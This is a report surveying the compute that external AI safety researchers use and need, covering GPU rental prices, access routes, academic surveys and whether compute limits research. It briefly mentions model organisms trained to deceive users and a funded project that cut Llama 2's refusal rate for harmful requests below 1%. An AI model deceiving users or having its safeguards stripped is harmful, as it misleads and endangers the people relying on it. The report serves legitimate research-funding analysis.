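# How Much Compute External AI Safety Researchers Use and Need: Surveys and Estimates

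## What compute is and how safety researchers outside the labs obtain it

AI safety research studies how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. Much of it happens inside the companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. External safety researchers work outside these companies, at universities, at nonprofits or independently. Their work is mostly experimental and requires compute, meaning processing that researchers buy either as time on specialised chips or as calls to a model that a company hosts. External researchers have far less compute than the companies do. Foundations and governments that want more safety research therefore have to decide how much compute to pay for, with little evidence to guide them. Few surveys have asked safety researchers alone, so much of the evidence concerns academic AI researchers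 in general.

Universities have much less compute than industry. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the compute used for notable AI models has doubled roughly every five months, that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable models of 2024, and that the research organisation Epoch AI identified none from academia. They also cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four chips at a time. But external safety researchers seldom want to build frontier models, so this gap is a poor measure of what they lack. A better measure is how much compute their own experiments need, which varies with the kind of work.

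Three kinds of safety research come up repeatedly in discussions of compute. Interpretability researchers examine the numbers a model computes between input and output to find out how it arrives at its answers. Evaluation researchers give a model questions or tasks to find out what it can do and how it tends to behave. Researchers who build model organisms train a model to show a harmful trait, such as deceiving its users, so they can study the trait under controlled conditions.

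What researchers pay for depends on the kind of work. Interpretability requires the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so researchers usually run freely downloadable ("open-weight") models on chips they control. They need the same kind of chips to train a model organism. Researchers evaluating a closed commercial model need no chips of their own and pay only for queries.

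### GPU-hours, tokens and dollars

Graphics processing units, or GPUs, are chips that perform many multiplications at once. A GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour, or four running for fifteen minutes. Chips do different amounts of work in an hour, so a figure in GPU-hours means little without the name of the chip. Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*, lists the rental company Massed Compute's hourly prices for Nvidia chips on 8 October 2026: $0.97 for an L40S, $1.35 for an A100, $2.73 for an H100 and $3.62 for an H200. At those prices, 10,000 GPU-hours could cost anywhere from $9,700 to $36,200. The price alone doesn't determine which chip is the better buy, because Mills timed three models and found that the best card for one was not the best for another.

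One GPU running all year delivers 8,760 GPU-hours. Completed rentals of the H100, a GPU commonly used in AI research, were priced at $2.74 an hour on 16 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At that price, a year costs about $24,000. The median advertised price that week was $3.53, or about $30,900 for the year. The two series use different data and methods, and the lower one gives more weight to high-volume rentals, so a researcher who rents a single chip may well pay closer to the higher figure. A year on an A100 at Massed Compute's price would cost about $11,800.

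Companies that host models charge by the token instead. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word, and the customer pays separately for the tokens sent in and the tokens the model generates. To get from GPU-hours to tokens one needs the speed of generation and the utilisation, which is the fraction of available chip time during which the chip does useful work:

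dollars per million tokens = hourly price × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × tokens per second × utilisation)

Mills measured Kolibri, a text-generating model, at 1,884.8 tokens a second. At that speed, a machine rented for $2.74 an hour produces about 6.8 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost about $0.40. Over a full year it would produce about 59 billion tokens for the same $24,000. If the machine is idle 90% of the time, a million tokens cost about $4. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) gives a somewhat lower range of $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens for people who run open-weight models on rented chips. Ornn sells price data, and its range also assumes full utilisation, which a small research group with irregular workloads will rarely reach. For such a group, paying a host by the token can be cheaper than renting a chip, provided the group doesn't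 need access to the model's internals.

All of these prices change over the length of a grant. A composite H100 price in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* fell from $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023 to $2.79 in July 2025. One-year H100 contracts then rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. By the autumn, H100 rental prices had risen 35% since January and H200 prices 160%, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*, which used data that Ornn supplied to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A researcher who had budgeted at January prices could then afford only about 74% of the planned H100-hours, or 38% of the planned H200-hours.

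Token prices, by contrast, had fallen nearly 60% since May, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors in November, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026). If that average applied to the models a safety researcher wants to test, the same credits would cover about two and a half times as many tokens as in May. It may not apply, since evaluators often need the newest and most expensive models. Still, the amount of compute a grant could buy could have risen or fallen over the year, depending on whether the researcher bought queries or rented chips.

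Recent reports on the GPU market conflict. In late November 2026, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. A TechCrunch report of 3 December, relayed in World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失*, found that the main price indexes had stayed fairly stable, with the caveat that their data came mostly from smaller specialist GPU clouds and not from the giants that dominate demand. A budget in dollars is therefore hard to interpret unless it specifies the chip and the date.

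### The routes by which compute arrives

External researchers obtain compute in seven main ways, and many combine several.

- On a university cluster, staff and students share GPUs that the institution has bought, usually through a queue.
- On a donated cluster, a nonprofit or philanthropist pays for the chips and researchers use them free of charge, as on the 256 A100s that CAIS, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has offered to safety researchers.
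- On a national supercomputer, a government pays for the machine and a committee or programme office awards time to researchers who apply.
- Cloud credits are prepaid money that researchers can spend only on the machines of one cloud company.
- API credits are prepaid money for querying a hosted model through its programming interface (API), and the host deducts the cost token by token.
- A cash grant may include a budget line for compute, which the researcher spends with whichever supplier is cheapest or has chips free.
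- A fellowship budget is a sum that a training programme for new researchers sets aside for each fellow's experiments.

Cloud credits can buy less than half as much compute as the same amount of cash. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's price for H100s reserved in advance as $5.97 an hour. At that price, $10,000 in Amazon credits would buy about 1,675 H100-hours, while $10,000 in cash would buy about 3,650 at the $2.74 market price. API credits are of little use to interpretability researchers in any amount, because a host normally returns text and perhaps some probabilities, but not the model's internal activity.

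Cash is the most flexible form of support, but for part of 2026 it could not always buy compute. SemiAnalysis recorded on-demand H100s, which customers rent by the hour without a contract, as sold out from February to April. Customers who already had them kept them even after prices rose. A researcher whose grant arrived that February might have been unable to rent chips without signing a longer contract.

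Public machines are free to use, but researchers have to apply for time on them. In the United States, the National Science Foundation's ACCESS programme offers allocations in tiers, from small requests that it approves quickly to large ones that go through competitive review, and has served more than 2,000 institutions. A newer scheme, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. Allen and Taufer point out that use of such national resources remains concentrated. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive category in the US, made up about 71% of users and consumed roughly three-quarters of the computing time. Allen and Taufer attribute this partly to the staff and time needed to compete for resources, which well-funded universities have and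 others don't. Independent safety researchers, who have no grants office or campus cluster, are presumably worse placed still, though they write only about universities.

Public access to compute is also changing. The award that pays for ACCESS is due to end in 2027, and in September 2026 the foundation granted $35 million for an operations centre to make the NAIRR pilot permanent. Nobody can yet say how much of that capacity safety researchers will get.

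University clusters are just as uneven. Allen and Taufer compared yearly computing research spending at 146 R1 universities. The median was $6.1 million in states that qualify for a federal programme to build up research capacity, and $14.9 million in other states. These figures cover all computing research, not GPUs specifically, so they suggest but don't prove that a safety researcher's local supply of compute depends a good deal on which university employs her.

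### Access, use, stated need and unmet demand

Studies of researchers' compute measure different quantities that are often treated as the same. Access is the compute a researcher could use. Use is what she consumed in a given period. Stated need is what she says a project or a year of work requires. Unmet demand is what she would use at a stated price, minus what she can already get.

A hypothetical university researcher gets 10,000 free H100-hours a year from a national supercomputer. Last year she used 7,000 because her approval came late and she spent the last two months writing. In a proposal for next year, she puts her need at 40,000, based on a list of every experiment she would like to run, without accounting for how many she has time to set up and analyse. If she kept the 10,000 free hours and could buy more at $2.74 each from a grant that also pays her assistant, she would use 16,000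 in total. If the extra hours were free, she would use 25,000.

| Measure | H100-hours a year |
|---|---|
| Access | 10,000 |
| Use (last year) | 7,000 |
| Stated need (next year) | 40,000 |
| Unmet demand at $2.74 an hour | 6,000 |
| Unmet demand at no charge | 15,000 |

All of these answers are honest, but they lead to different estimates of her unmet need. A funder who subtracts use from stated need gets 33,000 hours, worth about $90,000, while she would choose to buy only 6,000 hours, worth about $16,400. A funder who looks only at use might conclude that she needs nothing, since she left 3,000 free hours unused. The price matters as much as the choice of measure. Her unmet demand is two and a half times as large when the compute is free as when it comes out of the same money as her assistant's pay. A survey question such as "how much more compute could you use?" gives no price, so each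 respondent has to imagine one.

The table also leaves out when compute was available and whether the GPUs could work together. An hour on a shared machine in July does not help with a deadline in May, and 10,000 hours on single GPUs cannot replace eight GPUs working together if the model is too large to fit on one. Annual totals can make a researcher look well supplied in a year when she spent weeks waiting for compute.

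These distinctions matter because a funder has to decide how much compute to fund before the research begins. If the amount is too low, the researcher has to wait in a queue, drop the repeat runs that would show whether a result was due to chance, or use a smaller model that may not show the behaviour under study. Some projects need very little compute. One project that CAIS lists as supported by its cluster reduced the rate at which Meta's Llama 2 model refused harmful requests to below 1% on a budget of a few hundred dollars. At $2.74 an hour, $300 pays for less than five days on one H100.

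Overestimating compute needs wastes money in ways that are harder to see. A funder who reserved eight H100s for a year at the March 2026 contract price of $2.35 per GPU-hour would owe about $165,000 whether or not anyone ran a job. If the chips did useful work half the time, each useful hour would cost $4.70, more than October's advertised hourly rate of $3.53, and about $82,000 that might have paid a researcher would go to idle hardware. Compared with renting at that hourly rate, the reservation saves money only if the chips are busy more than about two-thirds of the time.

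Companies also rent more compute than they need, but they can more easily recover some of the cost by reselling it. In December 2026, The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that AI startups had rented more than they could use, and World Journal's summary mentions one well-known startup that was reselling its surplus despite taking in tens of millions of dollars a month. A university group with spare hours on a donated or national machine usually has no right to sell them, so they expire unused.

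## How many GPUs academic researchers can use

Between 2021 and 2024, three research teams each counted GPUs and found that the typical researcher works with eight or fewer at a time. One team asked how many a researcher could use for a single experiment, another asked how many were available per person, and the third looked at how many were used for published papers. None reported a separate figure for safety researchers.

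### One to eight GPUs, for days at a time

The most detailed data come from *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun et al., 2024), a survey of academic AI researchers. Over three weeks in April 2024, the team recruited respondents by word of mouth, on Twitter and in Slack channels that several universities share. Fifty people at 35 institutions around the world replied, about 60% of them PhD students. The team asked each person about the compute available to them individually or for one project, because totals for a whole lab or department are a poor guide to what one student can run.

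Most of the 19 questions concerned hardware. For each of three classes of GPU, respondents said which models their university's cluster had, how much memory the largest had, and how long they could use 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or at least 64 of them at once. Desktop cards are the cheapest class. The popular RTX 3090 cost $1,300 in 2024 and has 24 gigabytes of memory. Workstation cards such as the A6000 cost $4,800 and have 48 gigabytes, and data-centre cards such as the A100 cost $19,000 and have 80 gigabytes. The remaining questions covered what people used GPUs for, their monthly cloud budget, the connections between machines, the largest model they had trained from scratch, and how satisfied they were.

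The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Respondents with more access could use four for weeks, or eight to sixteen for days. Access to data-centre GPUs was 50% more common than access to desktop or workstation GPUs, but only 10% of respondents, about five people, could use H100s, which were then the newest generation.

Some 85% of respondents had no budget for cloud compute. Khandelwal and colleagues attribute this to cost. A university could buy a machine with eight A100s for under $200,000, while reserving the equivalent from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000. Over five years of constant use, that is about $0.57 per GPU-hour for the purchased machine and $1.86 for Amazon. The $0.57 figure excludes electricity and staff, and it would be higher if the machine sat idle some of the time. But a student whose department already owns the machine pays nothing to use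 it, which helps explain why few students have a cloud budget.

Two-thirds of respondents (66%) rated their satisfaction at 3 or lower on a scale of 1 to 5. This group ranges from people who chose 1, which meant "I cannot run most experiments that I wish to", to people who chose 3, which meant they could run many of those experiments but not all.

Respondents complained mostly about waiting and about connections between machines. One waited up to two or three days for GPUs, and another said that waits grew much longer near conference deadlines. For 41%, the cluster did not support jobs that span several machines, so its largest machine limited the size of the model they could work with, however many GPUs the university owned.

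Between 70% and 80% used their GPUs to train small models, run existing ones, or fine-tune them, which means training an existing model further on new data. A smaller share, 57%, analysed models, the category closest to interpretability. Only 17% pre-trained models, meaning they trained them from scratch on a large dataset, and those models had fewer than a billion parameters (weights).

The comments show how much institutions differ. A professor at an American liberal arts college had no cluster, only a desktop computer with four RTX 3090s. A respondent in Switzerland was looking forward to a national scheme that would give the country's universities 1,000 H100s. Khandelwal and colleagues found that the true number was 10,000. This tenfold error about a prominent national scheme is a reason for some caution about the other self-reported numbers.

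### What four GPUs can pre-train

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the common assumption in the field that academics can't pre-train models by measuring how long it would take to reproduce nine published models on the hardware their respondents described. Five were different sizes of Pythia, a family of open language models. The others were the language models RoBERTa and Mamba and the image models ConvNeXt and ViT.

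The team did not train any of the models to the end. For each combination of model and hardware, they found the largest batch of data that fitted in memory, timed a few training steps on random data, and multiplied by the number of steps in the original training run. They then repeated the measurement with up to 22 combinations of memory-saving settings, such as splitting the model's state across GPUs or moving part of it to the computer's ordinary memory, and kept the fastest. The whole exercise covered nearly 3,000 configurations and took about 2,000 GPU-hours. These are the resulting times for Pythia, in days:

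| Pythia model (parameters) | 4 RTX 3090s | 4 A6000s | 4 A100s | 4 H100s | 8 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 410 million | 35 | 26 | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| 1 billion | 77 | 40 | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| 2.8 billion | 485 | 150 | 71 | 31 | 15 |
| 6.9 billion | 1,769 | 819 | 170 | 69 | 32 |

The one-billion-parameter model takes 18 days to train on four A100s, or 72 GPU-days. With the software's default settings, it would take 41 days on the same GPUs. Its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Across the models, training with the best settings on eight A100s took about a third of the original compute.

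The team also estimated training time by dividing the arithmetic a training run requires by the chip's advertised speed, as someone writing a budget might. For the Pythia models, this underestimated training time on default settings by a factor of six on average.

Some academic researchers can pre-train small models. Four A100s for several weeks are enough for a billion-parameter model, though only the better-off survey respondents had that much access. Someone with four A100s for a few days can pre-train the 160-million-parameter model but not much more. The 6.9-billion-parameter model takes a month even on eight H100s, which almost nobody in the survey had.

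The times are also for a single run, and research usually needs several. Comparing two training recipes with three repeats each would take six runs, or 108 days on four A100s for the billion-parameter model. Pythia models are trained on relatively little data. Khandelwal and colleagues note that OLMo-1B, a model of similar size, was trained on ten times as many tokens, which would increase the training time from 18 days to about six months. Real runs also lose time to crashes and other overhead that a benchmark of a few steps doesn't capture.

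Money is less of an obstacle than these training times suggest. At the October 2026 price of $2.74 an hour, renting four H100s for eight days to train the billion-parameter model would cost about $2,100, and renting eight for 32 days to train the 6.9-billion-parameter model would cost about $16,800. Many research grants could cover that. But a student who depends on a shared cluster has the separate problem of getting eight GPUs for a month without interruption, and 85% of respondents had no cloud budget to rent them instead.

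Safety researchers seldom pre-train models themselves, so the measurements are more useful to them for converting GPU counts into computing time. A job on four GPUs can take 8 days or 77, depending on the chip.

### Fifteen people with 86% of the GPUs

An older and larger survey, *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (Lee, Puerto and colleagues, 2023), shows how unevenly GPUs are distributed among researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. The team emailed members of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the field's main professional body, in July 2021 and also advertised on Twitter. They received 312 responses within 17 days, about a quarter of them from people in industry.

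Survey respondents could give a rough estimate of the average number of GPUs, or equivalent chips, available to them, and 229 did. Heads of research groups gave a figure per researcher. Of the 229 respondents, 62% had fewer than eight GPUs. Fifteen had more than 100 each, with a maximum of 3,000, and together they accounted for 85.6% of the roughly 11,200 GPUs reported.

Dividing 11,200 GPUs by 229 people gives a mean of about 49, but hardly any respondents had close to that many. Without the top 15, the mean for the remaining 214 people falls to about 7.5. One person with 3,000 GPUs raises the mean for the whole group by 13 but barely changes the median. More than half of the respondents had fewer than eight GPUs, so the median is below eight.

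A mean is useful for estimating how many GPUs a community has in total, but not for showing a funder what a typical applicant can already use. A funder who read that NLP researchers averaged 49 GPUs each might conclude that a grant for eight more would make no difference, when it would at least double what most of them had.

Some of the 15 were probably industry researchers, since researchers at large companies reported more GPUs than others and had the highest share of extreme values. But Lee and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in GPU counts between any two job sectors. They conclude that outliers, about 6% of respondents, explain most of the apparent gap between industry and academia.

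GPU counts alone may be a poor measure of whether researchers have enough compute. In the same survey, researchers at small companies reported some of the lowest counts, but they were the group least likely to say that a lack of compute had stopped them from running an important experiment. Over the whole sample, 57.4% said that this had happened to them in the past year.

### What published papers disclose

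For *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025), Hao, Huang and colleagues collected 34,828 papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. They used keywords to pick out 5,889 about foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other systems build on. They then used GPT-4o mini, a language model, to extract the number and type of GPUs from the papers.

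The median accepted paper used four GPUs. The mean was 46, with a standard deviation of 933, so GPU use is skewed among papers, as Lee and colleagues found it is among people. Only about a thousand papers gave a count, so a few with thousands of GPUs each could produce that spread. Some of those values may be genuine, and others may be mistakes by the language model. The number of GPUs per paper stayed steady over the three years, even as papers on foundation models rose from 2% to 35% of accepted papers. Papers on pre-training used significantly more GPUs than papers on fine-tuning or running models.

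These figures measure only the GPUs used in published projects. A researcher with four GPUs plans a paper that four GPUs can support, and if she drops an idea because it needs 64, the data don't include it. A median of four could therefore mean that four GPUs are plenty, or that researchers scaled down their projects to fit the GPUs they had.

Most papers say little about their compute. Only 16.5% gave the number of GPUs. For the type of GPU, Hao and colleagues report 16.8% in one sentence and 24.2% a few lines later, without explaining the difference. To find out what the papers had left out, they surveyed 229 first authors about 312 papers in late 2024, paying each a $20 gift card. (Both numbers also happen to occur in Lee and colleagues' survey, which was a separate exercise three years earlier.)

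When asked, authors could usually supply the information, giving a GPU count for 288 of the papers and a running time in hours for 281. Extraction from the papers themselves found no figure for 59.7% of these counts and 88.6% of these running times, which leaves about 32 of the 281 papers with usable hours. Hao and colleagues also write that human readers found hours in 249 of the papers, but 249 is 88.6% of 281, the same share they report as missing, so it is probably the number of papers without the figure. Missing running times are the worst gap for a funder, who can't calculate a project's GPU-hours without them.

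The published counts also tend to be too low. Hao and colleagues compared the published number with the author's own answer for 140 papers. The author reported more GPUs than the paper did in 46.4% of cases, fewer in 15%, and the same number in 38.6%. Some respondents explained that they had run experiments that they left out of the paper, or had used several machines and reported only the one that ran most of the work.

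Conference rules may lead more papers to report their compute. NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, asks authors to state the compute used for each experiment and whether the whole project, including failed runs, used more than the paper reports. ICLR and COLM, two other major conferences, let authors decide whether to report compute. Reporting rates tend to be higher at conferences with reporting requirements, though still far from complete.

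The study's best-known result is a correlation between compute and success, but the paper and the project's website describe it differently. The paper's abstract links more compute to more citations and to national funding. *Chasing Compute*, the website summary by Hao, Huang and colleagues, lists acceptance rates instead of citations. The evidence on acceptance is thin. Rejected papers at ICLR used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar, and no other conference in the study releases its rejected papers. Rich and well-connected groups also have more of other resources besides GPUs, so the correlation doesn't show how much the GPUs contributed.

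### Four to eight H100s as a requirement

In May 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) brought together fifteen AI researchers and ten specialists in shared computing facilities to discuss what a national AI resource should offer. *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources* (Gil and Jha, 2024) suggests that "a typical requirement might be 4-8 H100s" for the thousands of researchers and students who fine-tune or run an existing foundation model.

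This is a stated need based on the participants' judgement. Gil and Jha did not survey anyone or show a calculation. They are also inconsistent about how many researchers need the most GPUs. They write in the main text that few researchers need hundreds of GPUs for weeks, but their table of requirements lists many as needing 100 or more. Both could be true if many people need a large number briefly, but Gil and Jha don't say so.

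Together, the workshop's figure and the previous month's survey by Khandelwal and colleagues imply that researchers were short of newer chips more than of chips in general. The typical respondent already had four GPUs, but nine out of ten had no H100s. Four H100s train the billion-parameter Pythia model more than twice as fast as four A100s and almost ten times as fast as four RTX 3090s. A funder who compared only GPU counts would conclude that the typical researcher already met the lower end of the workshop's requirement.

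The workshop's participants also described their own facilities. David Bau, whose lab at Northeastern University works on interpretability, said each of his researchers had roughly one 48-gigabyte GPU for trying things out. They ran larger experiments on a handful of shared university machines with eight A100s each, and the largest on nonprofit clusters with dozens of such machines. At Carnegie Mellon University, two departments shared 448 GPUs among well over 200 active users. A group at the University of Texas at Dallas had six GPUs of its own and had received $70,000 in credits from Oracle.

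The most recent source, Allen and Taufer's November 2026 article, gives the same figures for academic AI researchers as Khandelwal and colleagues, so its figures describe April 2024. The article also includes evidence that research money has become more concentrated since then. Among PhD-granting computing departments, research spending at the 90th percentile rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million in the latest year, while spending at the 10th and 25th percentiles barely changed. If departments' hardware has grown in line with their research spending, the best-equipped departments have pulled further ahead, and the median researcher may have gained little.

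### Weaknesses of the GPU counts

Khandelwal and colleagues had only fifty respondents, so even with a random sample, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points for the 85% without a cloud budget and about thirteen for the 66% with low satisfaction. The respondents also chose themselves. The survey circulated on Twitter and probably attracted people with complaints about compute, which would exaggerate the dissatisfaction. It may also have missed people who gave up on GPU-heavy research because they had no GPUs, which would make access look better than it is. Nobody knows which effect is larger. Lee and colleagues had more respondents but the same problem. They warn that their sample does not represent the field, and they received no responses from Africa.

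Shared machines cause a different kind of error, because many users can report access to the same GPUs. If each of 200 users at Carnegie Mellon truthfully said they could get eight GPUs, their answers would add up to 1,600 GPUs on a cluster of 448. They couldn't all use eight in the same week, and many would want to near a conference deadline. Stella Yu of the University of Michigan told the NSF workshop that large jobs on shared campus machines waited a long time in the queue and sometimes never ran. If a one-day job waits two days to start, and the researcher can't plan the next one until she sees the result, she gets about a third of the computing her nominal access implies.

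The counts are also getting old, since all of them date from 2024 or earlier and Lee and colleagues' is from 2021, before ChatGPT. Universities have bought newer chips since then, and Carnegie Mellon had 32 H100s on order at the time of the workshop. But the models researchers want to study may also have grown. At the usual 16-bit precision, a model takes up two gigabytes of memory per billion parameters. Four A100s can therefore hold at most 160 billion parameters, and four RTX 3090s fewer than 50 billion, with no room left for computation. Researchers who want to look inside a larger open-weight model have to find more GPUs or compress the model, and compression may change the behaviour under study.

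For safety researchers, the survey's most serious omission may be compute from outside the university. Khandelwal and colleagues asked which GPUs people could use on their university's cluster. A student in Bau's lab who answered literally would have listed the workstation and the campus machines but left out the nonprofit clusters where the lab ran its largest experiments. A safety researcher who relied on the Center for AI Safety's donated A100s might have reported almost no compute.

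Spending on hosted models is missing as well. Neither Khandelwal and colleagues nor Lee and colleagues asked about it. Hao and colleagues asked authors for their API costs in dollars, but don't report the results in the text of their paper. In a GPU count, researchers who evaluate closed models appear to have the fewest resources in the field, even if they have $50,000 in API credits.

Hao and colleagues come closest to a figure for safety researchers, because they sorted papers by subject and two of their categories overlap with safety. Security includes research on attacks against models, and explainable AI includes work on how models reason. Security papers had a lower median GPU count than others, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both categories also include much work unrelated to preventing serious harm from AI.

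A safety researcher at a university with an ordinary cluster can probably use about as many GPUs as her colleagues, so a handful is a reasonable first guess for what her department provides. Donated clusters and API credits could put her well above that. The surveys can't be used to estimate GPU access for independent researchers or small nonprofits, because Khandelwal and colleagues questioned only academics and the other two teams did not report independent researchers' GPUs separately.

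## Whether compute is what holds researchers back

The binding constraint on a researcher's work is the input that would raise her output most if she had more of it. Even for a researcher with very little compute, that input may be something else.

A hypothetical lab has 12 researcher-months and 8,000 H100-hours for the coming year. Its usual project takes four researcher-months and 2,000 hours, so it has enough people for three projects and enough compute for four. Four more researcher-months would allow a fourth project, but extra compute would not. If each project took 4,000 hours instead, compute would limit the lab to two. Knowing how many GPUs a researcher has is therefore not enough to tell whether a lack of compute is limiting her work.

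Economists call inputs like these strong complements, because each is worth little without the other. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the idea to AI research in general: if the compute for running models grows much faster than the human workforce, each extra unit of that compute adds less to research. Real projects are less rigid than the example, since a researcher with plenty of compute can sometimes save time by trying every option instead of working out which one to try.

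### The CSET survey

The most thorough study of what limits AI researchers came from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In June and July 2022, CSET surveyed researchers in the United States about compute, data and talent, and it published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) is a shorter version presented at AAAI, a leading AI conference.

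The team collected 27,172 email addresses of people with a US affiliation who had published in 20 leading AI journals and conferences between 2016 and 2021. Most people on that list were academics, so the team added 3,894 addresses of industry researchers and engineers it found through LinkedIn. The survey drew 533 responses, and 410 people finished it. Of those 410, 67% worked in academia, 29% in industry and 3% in government.

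Gelles and colleagues don't give an overall response rate, but if every address received an invitation, it was about 1.7%. With so few replies, the respondents may differ from those who didn't reply in ways nobody can check. CSET's *Compute Survey 2022*, the public archive of the survey materials, describes 47 extra responses from the team's own networks. The team left them out of the analysis, and including them did not change the core results.

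Respondents thought of the project from the past five years that they believed had contributed most to their field, then rated what was important to its success. About 90% rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important, compared with 52% for large amounts of compute and 51% for unique data. These ratings show that nearly every successful project needed skilled people, but not that one more skilled person would have helped more than extra compute.

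A question about money comes closer to testing whether compute is a binding constraint. Respondents were asked what they would spend on first if the budget of their current or most recent project doubled. About half (52%) would have hired researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would have bought more or better compute, and a similar share would have collected or cleaned data. The answers may partly reflect who pays for compute. About 82% of academics used computers on their own premises, and 46% used nothing else, so many had little reason to spend a grant on compute their university already supplied.

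The team also asked how often in the previous two years a shortage of compute, data or available researchers had led respondents to reject, revise or abandon a project. They rejected and abandoned projects for lack of data or people more often than for lack of compute, and the differences were statistically significant. Data was again the most common reason for revising projects, but compute and people were about level. Compute had led 76% of respondents to revise a project at least sometimes, while 43% had never rejected one because of it. Compute shortages therefore seem to change the design of projects more often than they stop them. The survey did not measure how much worse the revised projects were.

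Researchers may also be biased towards rating their own contribution highly. *The AI innovation race*, a summary of the CSET report by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports that CSET itself warned of this bias in respondents' views on what drives AI progress. Some 59% strongly agreed that compute had driven progress over the past decade, but only 40% strongly agreed that it would over the next one. For better algorithms, which researchers supply, the share rose from 31% to 53%. The same bias could have inflated the 90% for talent.

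Academics reported spending significantly less money than industry researchers on their most compute-intensive project, but the two groups' GPU-hours did not differ meaningfully. Gelles and colleagues trust the GPU-hours more, partly because a researcher who uses a machine that the university bought years ago may report a cost of $0. They acknowledge that academics may have used slower chips. They also don't report results separately for the companies that build frontier models, where a gap would matter most. Compute may be uneven even within those companies, since Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that some employees say they have little more than academics.

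Respondents whose projects used the most compute were the most concerned that a lack of it would limit their contribution over the next decade, and academics among them were more concerned than any other group. Heavy users also more often changed their plans for lack of compute and more often made compute their top budget priority. Gelles and colleagues warn that offering everyone compute could widen existing gaps, because heavy users would be the most motivated to accept it.

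### Researchers who have learned to do without

Gelles and her co-author Ronnie Kinoshita explained these results in an AIhub interview, *Is compute the binding constraint on AI research?* (2024). They think academics with little compute have settled into subfields and projects that don't need much, and so worry less about compute than policymakers expect. One survey respondent said, "I'm intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things".

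This kind of adaptation leads a survey to understate the constraint. Suppose the hypothetical lab could also do large projects, each of which takes the same four researcher-months but 8,000 H100-hours and is worth two small ones. The best plan then depends on how much compute the lab has:

| H100-hours available | Best use of 12 researcher-months | Output, in small projects |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Three small projects | 3 |
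| 12,000 | One large and two small projects | 4 |
| 24,000 | Three large projects | 6 |

With 8,000 hours of compute, the lab does three small projects, has hours left over and truthfully reports that it is short of people. Yet tripling its compute would double its output without any new staff. Even 4,000 extra hours, worth about $11,000 at $2.74 each, would raise output as much as four more months of a researcher's time, and that time would probably cost more.

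CSET's questions about rejected and abandoned projects cover only projects that somebody considered, so they would miss a researcher who gave up on large models years ago and no longer considers projects that need them. The question about a doubled budget has the same weakness, because it starts from the project she is already doing.

Adaptation would also explain why heavy users worry most, but a simpler explanation is that light users do work that has never needed much compute. The survey can't distinguish the two. Adapting to limited compute doesn't always hold research back much. The respondent who avoided compute-heavy projects added that there were "several lifetimes worth of projects" that didn't need it, and Allen and Taufer note that academics have often responded to scarce resources with ideas that later worked at larger scale. For a safety researcher, the loss depends on what she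 studies instead. If she studies deception in a small model because she can't run a large one, she may lose little or a great deal, depending on whether the two models deceive in the same way.

### Wanting more of a free good

Surveys can overstate researchers' need for compute when the compute on offer is free, and the CSET survey contains an example. Asked which of five resources would be useful for the government to provide, 268 respondents chose compute, at least half of the sample. Only about a fifth put compute first when spending an imaginary budget of their own. The two questions aren't strictly comparable, since respondents could choose several government resources but only one top priority. Still, only in the budget question did compute have to compete with staff for the same money. Grant funding was the most popular of the government resources, chosen by 325 respondents. One respondent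 argued that governments are bad at predicting what researchers will need and should let researchers decide.

Lee and colleagues had a similar problem in their 2021 survey of NLP researchers. They asked how often respondents felt that the community would have valued their work more, for example by accepting a rejected paper, if they had had more compute. Of the respondents, 34.3% answered often or always, 34.3% sometimes, and 31.4% rarely or never. The question included neither a price nor an alternative to compute, so someone who would gain even more from an extra colleague could truthfully answer "always".

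It also concerns recognition, not the quality of the research. If reviewers prefer papers with larger experiments, more compute can help a researcher's career without making her findings more reliable. The results of the two surveys are therefore compatible, since most researchers may believe that a lack of compute sometimes limits their recognition, and half of them may still prefer to hire someone first.

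Publication records are a partial check on what researchers say. Chen, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact*, examined 13,921 papers from three leading NLP conferences between 2020 and 2025. They estimated each paper's hardware as the number of GPUs times the chip's peak speed, based on the largest set-up the paper mentioned. In each year from 2020 to 2023, the fifth of papers with the most hardware had 84% to 90% of the total hardware but only 27% to 32% of the citations. After adjusting for factors such as year, conference and topic, ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of only about 3.5 percentile points in a paper's citation ranking.

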